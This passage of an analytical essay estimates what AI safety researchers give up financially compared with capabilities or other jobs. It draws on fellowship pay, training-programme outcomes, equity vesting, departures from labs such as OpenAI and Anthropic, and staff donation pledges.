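People can enter safety research without a doctorate through Anthropic's safety fellowship, which also requires no machine-learning experience or publications. Fellows earn $3,850 a week, or about $67,000 over four months, compared with $41,000 in the software job. More than 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer, according to Anthropic's advertisement for its mid-2026 cohorts. However, Kidd believed that the programme accepted only about 2% of applicants.

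For the few graduates who could go straight to a lab, a doctorate costs much more than $440,000. Kidd thought that a junior engineer at a lab could expect around $350,000 a year. A student on a $35,000 stipend would therefore give up $315,000 a year, or almost $1.6 million over five years. But if the graduate could earn the same $350,000 on a lab's safety team, that loss comes from becoming a student rather than from choosing safety.

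### Philosophers and policy analysts

A philosopher who joins a safety team usually has a p close to zero, because labs don't hire philosophers to train models. The cost is then A minus W, which is often negative.

Celia Ford (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, puts median pay for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics at $80,000 to $124,000, depending on the subject. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. A philosopher who left a $100,000 job for a $300,000 safety job would gain $200,000 a year.

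Two philosophy professors, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin, joined Google DeepMind in 2026, though their pay is not public. Several economists also moved to labs, including Chad Jones and Anton Korinek. Median salaries probably understate what such prominent academics earned before, so their gains may be smaller than a comparison with those medians suggests. Money may not have been the main attraction. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who joined OpenAI, argued that decisions inside the companies would matter more to the future of AI than most people realise, and that outsiders couldn't see those decisions.

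Policy analysts may have better-paid alternatives than philosophers do. MATS found that safety employers wanted people who had worked in government and could explain technical matters to officials. Lobbying firms and technology companies pay for the same skills. An analyst who could earn $200,000 at one of them and takes $130,000 at a safety nonprofit gives up $70,000 a year, even though no lab would have hired them for capabilities research.

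### Where safety trainees go

There appears to be no public survey of the outside offers safety researchers had, so the evidence on p is indirect. Most of it comes from training programmes, which track their alumni.

According to Kidd, about 80% of the 446 people who had completed MATS by early 2026 had gone on to permanent work in AI safety, including some independent researchers living on grants. MATS reports that around 10% of alumni had co-founded AI safety start-ups, and that alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by about eight to one. Across nine fellowships with some 650 alumni, many of whom trained in policy, roughly 30 people were working at frontier labs outside the safety teams, and some of them were probably not researchers.

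These figures are weak evidence about p, because they cover only the jobs people took. A graduate who turns down three labs to join a charity looks the same in the data as a graduate whom all three labs rejected. The small number of people in capabilities jobs could mean that labs didn't want the others, or that people who train for safety work want to do it.

A late 2025 survey of MATS alumni is too unreliable to support a much higher p, although 50% to 100% of respondents in each cohort were at frontier labs. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply. The survey's table also puts 83% to 100% of each cohort at safety organisations, while its summary gives 50% to 80% or more.

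Selection rates are more informative about beginners. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers. If Anthropic accepts 2% of applicants to its fellowship and hires about 40% of the fellows, fewer than one applicant in 100 gets a job there. Those are safety jobs, but a lab is unlikely to be much less selective when hiring people to train its models.

Completing a training programme doesn't guarantee a good chance of a job in the field. Employers also want to see a finished piece of research, according to Kidd, but the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that scholars felt far from having publishable results after the ten-week main programme. Applications to MATS have been growing by 40% to 70% a year, while the field grows by about 25%. Unless applicants are getting better very quickly, the average newcomer's chance of a job in the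 field is falling.

For those who do reach the required standard, p may be high. More than 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic to work on safety full-time. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year and that the best people could always find a job.

The job a safety researcher could have had also depends on the kind of safety research they do. Much interpretability work uses openly available models that are a generation behind the frontier, so someone can become very good at it without ever working on a large training run. MATS found that candidates commonly lack the ability to navigate a large production codebase, a skill that capabilities teams also need. A safety researcher who trains models with reinforcement learning has experience that a capabilities team can use immediately.

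### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

The founders of Mechanize are a well-documented example of researchers who moved the other way. Tamay Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch AI in 2022, and Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett had been researchers there. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said in *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* that their company would build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to make "the full automation of the economy" possible. Their investors included Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher.

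*A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) describes the angry reaction to the move. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic saw the announcement as almost confirming that Epoch AI's research had been contributing to capabilities work all along.

The critic's complaint also supports a high p. Epoch AI measures what models can do, and companies that train models need many of the same skills, because a task that tests a model can often be adapted to train it. In January 2026 Anthropic was offering $500,000 to $850,000 for work close to what Mechanize set out to do, building simulated settings in which models learn long tasks. Someone who had designed evaluations at a nonprofit might have been a good candidate.

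But three founders are not a sound basis for estimating a typical p. They persuaded investors to back a company, which is a different test from getting hired by a lab. Epoch AI is also on the edge of the safety field, since it studies how AI is developing rather than how to make it safe. And there is no comparable count of safety researchers who tried to move to capabilities work and failed.

### Who could have had the million-dollar job

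Sceptics object that only the best-paid researchers could ever have earned C. Earnings data from before the ChatGPT boom support them. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 American AI researchers to Census employment records. In 2021, the top 1% of those outside universities earned $1.94 million, more than three times as much as in 2001. Yet the average for 2011 to 2021 was about $158,000 for men and $113,000 for women. (These are 2015 dollars, and adding nearly 40% gives 2026 prices.)

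Academics who moved permanently to industry saw their earnings rise by 63% compared with similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. That increase would take a $150,000 salary to about $245,000, almost exactly A in the example and a quarter of C.

These averages cover everyone who had published mainly in AI and worked outside a university, few of whom worked at a frontier lab. Inside the labs, $1 million is no longer exceptional, since OpenAI's stock pay alone averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025. An ordinary researcher at a lab can therefore earn C. The objection still applies to p, because an ordinary AI researcher may not be able to get a job at a lab.

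The usual reply is that safety groups recruit from the same pool as the labs. Barnes wrote that METR has to hire people who "might otherwise work at frontier AI labs". She was asking for donations at the time, so she had a reason to stress the competition, but METR's recruiting is consistent with her account. In 2024, METR said the main bottleneck in one part of its work was a lack of people with substantial machine-learning research experience.

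Safety and capabilities research also draw on overlapping pools of beginners. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists separate tracks for safety, reinforcement learning, and the performance of machine-learning systems. Because the programme's main technical requirement is strong Python programming, many applicants to the safety track could plausibly have chosen a capabilities track instead.

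Some METR staff had worked in AI safety for years before they joined and would probably have taken another safety job if METR had not existed. This doesn't lower their opportunity cost. If a lab would have paid them $1 million, they are giving up the difference between that and their METR pay, even if they would never have accepted the offer.

METR has struggled to fill posts at salaries of up to $503,000, which is evidence that its recruits have a high chance (p) of getting a lab job. If its typical candidate had a 5% chance, they could expect an average of $287,500 elsewhere, and METR could probably fill its posts at $300,000. A shortage of people who can do the work also makes hiring harder, but those are the people labs are most likely to want.

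The reply is less convincing for nonprofits that pay less and hire more junior people. Someone who earns $155,000 at FAR.AI, the middle of its advertised range, might have a 5% chance of a lab job and otherwise expect $150,000 as a software engineer. By the formula, they give up $37,500 a year, while a colleague on the same salary whom a lab would certainly have hired gives up $845,000.

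## Researchers who gave up shares or gave them away

A researcher who quits a lab over safety can lose a lot of money, but the two best-known cases are weak evidence of how much. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $1.7 million of OpenAI equity in 2024 and kept it. Jacob Coxon lost all his Anthropic shares in 2026, but their value isn't public, and he was a capabilities researcher. Anthropic's founders and staff have promised far larger sums to charity, though they still hold most of that money.

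### Leaving before and after shares vest

Suppose a lab grants a researcher $2 million in shares, which vest monthly over four years after a six-month cliff. If the researcher leaves after five months, they get no shares and lose a large part of their pay for those months. They keep about $292,000 if they leave after seven months and $1.5 million if they leave after three years. The unvested shares were payment for work they will no longer do, so losing them costs the researcher money only if their next job pays less.

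OpenAI's applications chief, Fidji Simo, told staff that abolishing its vesting cliff was meant to encourage new employees to take risks, according to Bloomberg. The change also reduces how much employees forfeit by quitting early. The same researcher could now leave after four months with about $167,000 in shares.

People who leave with vested shares may still be unable to sell them. Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, the day after he started a company. He couldn't yet sell his vested OpenAI equity and was trying not to think about it.

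### Jacob Coxon's four months at Anthropic

Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had been there for four months, and staff had to stay for six before any shares vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Coxon told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

If his grant was worth $2 million at $25.91 a share, the price in Anthropic's tender offer that April, his four months of work would have earned him about 6,400 shares, worth $167,000 at that price and $534,000 at the November listing price. If he had stayed two more months, his shares would have been worth about $800,000 in total at the listing price. The real figures could be several times higher or lower, because the $2 million is a guess based on what start-ups of this kind offer research scientists.

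Coxon kept his OpenAI equity. He had spent three years at the two companies, so he was at OpenAI for roughly two years and eight months, long enough for two-thirds of a four-year grant to vest. OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, so he may well have kept more than he lost.

His resignation is weak evidence of what safety researchers give up because, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026), he worked on pretraining at both companies. He gave up capabilities pay because he was worried about safety. The total cost depends on his next job. If he joined another lab on similar terms, he would lose little beyond the shares for those four months, but at a nonprofit he would lose more every year.

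### Daniel Kokotajlo's OpenAI equity

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI's governance division in 2022 to forecast AI progress and quit in April 2024. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused to sign. His vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, most of his net worth, according to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald.

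The Wikipedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* gives a similar figure of about $2 million, citing Time magazine. A difference of $300,000 between the two estimates isn't surprising, because shares in a private company have no market price. Kokotajlo estimated that the equity was at least 85% of his family's net worth. If it was worth $1.7 million, the rest was at most $300,000.

Kokotajlo confirmed in May 2024 that he still had his shares. That month, after Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it had never taken back vested equity and never would. It told former staff that this applied whether or not they had signed. OpenAI's valuation has since risen from about $86 billion to $852 billion. The share price has risen less, but if he has kept his equity, it is probably worth several times what he thought he was giving up.

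He knowingly accepted the loss of $1.7 million, but he ended up not losing it. His decision is good evidence of how much money he was willing to give up to speak freely, but he is not an example of someone who lost a fortune.

He probably did lose his unvested equity, which drew much less attention. If he had a single four-year grant and left halfway through, he gave up about as much unvested equity as he had vested, or another $1.7 million at the prices of the time. He would have had to work at OpenAI for two more years to get it. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of AI.

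### Joe Benton and Josh Engels

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to evaluate AI risks at METR. Rai (2026) reports in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* that he wanted to work "from the outside" so that the public would know about these risks. Because he already did safety research at Anthropic, anything he gave up was a result of changing employers rather than choosing safety research.

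Benton may not have given up much salary by moving. In the summer of 2026, the midpoint of Anthropic's advertised salary range for an alignment researcher was only about $30,000 a year above METR's for evaluation staff. But someone with average Anthropic stock pay, very roughly $2 million a year, would give up more than 60 times as much in shares as in salary. Benton's pay isn't public, and he may have received far more or less than the average. He would normally have kept any shares that had already vested.

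Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for independent safety research at about the same time, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, so its employees can usually sell shares soon after they vest. Engels probably left with shares that were easy to sell, while Anthropic was still private when Benton left.

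People who leave may also turn down an offer to stay. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI tried to keep staff from joining Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's new company, by offering retention bonuses of more than $2 million and extra equity of $20 million or more. A safety researcher who refused an offer like that would give up much more than their current pay. Neither Benton nor Engels is known to have received such an offer.

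### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, mostly on the risks of advanced AI. Carlsmith (2025) explains his reasons at length in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* but does not give his pay. He thought the job might be the best way for him to help the transition to advanced AI go well.

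In the essay, Carlsmith treats the money mainly as a risk to his judgement. He worried that a high salary or a stake in the company might make him reluctant to push for anything that would hurt its sales. He planned to live so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose value.

A reader asked Carlsmith why he would accept equity. He replied that the sum was too large to turn down casually, partly because he could donate it. He also mentioned security, helping his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He decided to take the shares for the time being and perhaps give them up later.

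The shares have probably been worth a lot. If Anthropic granted him $1 million of stock at $14.10 a share, the price investors had paid that September, the grant was worth $5.9 million at the listing. About a quarter of it, or $1.5 million, would have vested in his first year. His salary increase is hard to estimate because Open Philanthropy's public filings leave out staff paid by a related company.

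Carlsmith also considered whether safety staff should be expected to refuse equity so that they have no financial interest in their employer's success. He pointed out that unless labs made up the difference in cash, safety jobs would become less attractive than capabilities jobs, especially to good researchers who care about both safety and money. Labs that now offer similar salaries to most of their safety and capabilities staff would then pay safety staff far less.

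### How common these departures are

Reported cases can't show how often safety researchers give up shares, because journalists write about people who leave with a public warning. They seldom hear about someone who quits quietly after a few months, or who waits for one more vesting date and then leaves. Researchers who turned down the job never appear in these reports. Mills notes that others who had resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. If so, Coxon is unusual among people who quit publicly, but the comparison doesn't cover those who quit without posting about it.

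Labs don't publish retention figures for their safety teams. The best available figure is for OpenAI and comes from Kokotajlo, a critic who had recently left but knew the teams well. He told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that nearly half of the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. The same figure for OpenAI's capabilities teams would be needed to tell whether safety staff were especially likely to leave.

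Even an exact count of departures wouldn't show how much money researchers gave up by leaving. Jan Leike, who with Sutskever had led OpenAI's work on controlling future superhuman systems, resigned in May 2024, publicly criticized the company's safety culture, and joined Anthropic the same month. Options that Anthropic granted in 2024 had risen in value about 66-fold on average by the listing. Leike's own terms aren't public, but someone who made the same move could easily have ended up richer than by staying. A safety researcher who left for a university at the same time would probably have lost a great deal, but Kokotajlo's figure would count both departures equally.

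### Pledges by Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the listing price, the pledges are worth $112 billion, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Each founder would give about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion. The amount kept by Chris Olah, the interpretability researcher among them, would be more than a METR researcher paid $503,000 a year could earn in 7,000 years.

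Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". The amount, which also depends on the share price, fell to about $100 billion at the low point in November and was about $170 billion on December 4.

Anthropic encourages other staff to donate shares by matching their gifts. It adds three shares for every one given by longer-serving employees, and one for every one given by newer staff. An Anthropic employee has said the match covers up to half of an early employee's equity and up to a quarter of a later employee's. An early employee with $10 million in shares could have a $5 million gift matched, and charities would receive $20 million in total. A later employee with the same holding could have $2.5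 million matched, for a total of $5 million.

TechCrunch estimates that Anthropic staff may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's match could add $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. If these estimates are right, about $15 billion of the pledges qualify for the higher match and $8 billion for the lower one. The $23 billion equals about 240 million shares, less than a tenth of the 2.8 billion options and RSUs that staff held in September. Most of their potential wealth is therefore unpledged, though they could still give more. Some staff pledges are firmer than the founders'. One employee, for example, has legally committed to give away half of their equity.

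Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to the Associated Press. They could sell some earlier in the 2026 tender offer, which allowed sales of up to $6 billion. Would-be buyers reportedly struggled to find staff willing to sell, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, and sales came to $4.66 billion. The employee who described the match believed many people had used money from earlier sales to exercise more options so they could give more later. This has worked well so far, but charities would have received less if the share price had collapsed.

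### Whether money given away is a cost

Suppose a safety researcher at a lab earns $1 million a year, including shares, and gives half of it away, while a METR researcher earns $395,000 and gives nothing. The difference between them is $605,000 before subtracting donations and $105,000 after.

One answer is to count gifts as a cost, which makes the gap $105,000. Researchers can't spend money they have given away, and including billions of dollars that will go to malaria nets would be misleading if the aim is to find out whether safety researchers are getting rich. Many of these people might not have taken a lab job without the chance to donate. However, if the researcher would have lost half of the $500,000 to tax and the gift is fully deductible, it reduces what they can spend by only $250,000.

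The other answer is that donated income still counts as pay, because giving it away is one way of using it, like buying a house. The lab researcher could stop donating next year and keep the full $1 million, whereas the METR researcher would have to change jobs to get it.

Counting donated shares as pay is better for comparing safety pay with capabilities pay. Anthropic's donation match depends on when people joined, not on what they work on, so a pretraining engineer can give away as much as an alignment researcher. Their donations reflect their values, not pay they gave up by choosing safety research. Leaving those shares out is more useful for judging how much someone stands to gain personally from a lab's success, provided that they can't take the gift back. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, for example, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it.

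Giving also changes who loses money when a researcher leaves a lab. Someone who always gave away everything above $395,000 would have just as much to spend after moving from the $1 million job to METR, but charities would lose the $605,000. The donation match can make the charities' loss much larger. If an early Anthropic employee forfeits $1 million in unvested shares, half of which they would have donated with a 3:1 match, the employee loses $500,000 and charities lose $2 million. So even an employee who wants none of the money for themselves can have a strong financial reason to stay.
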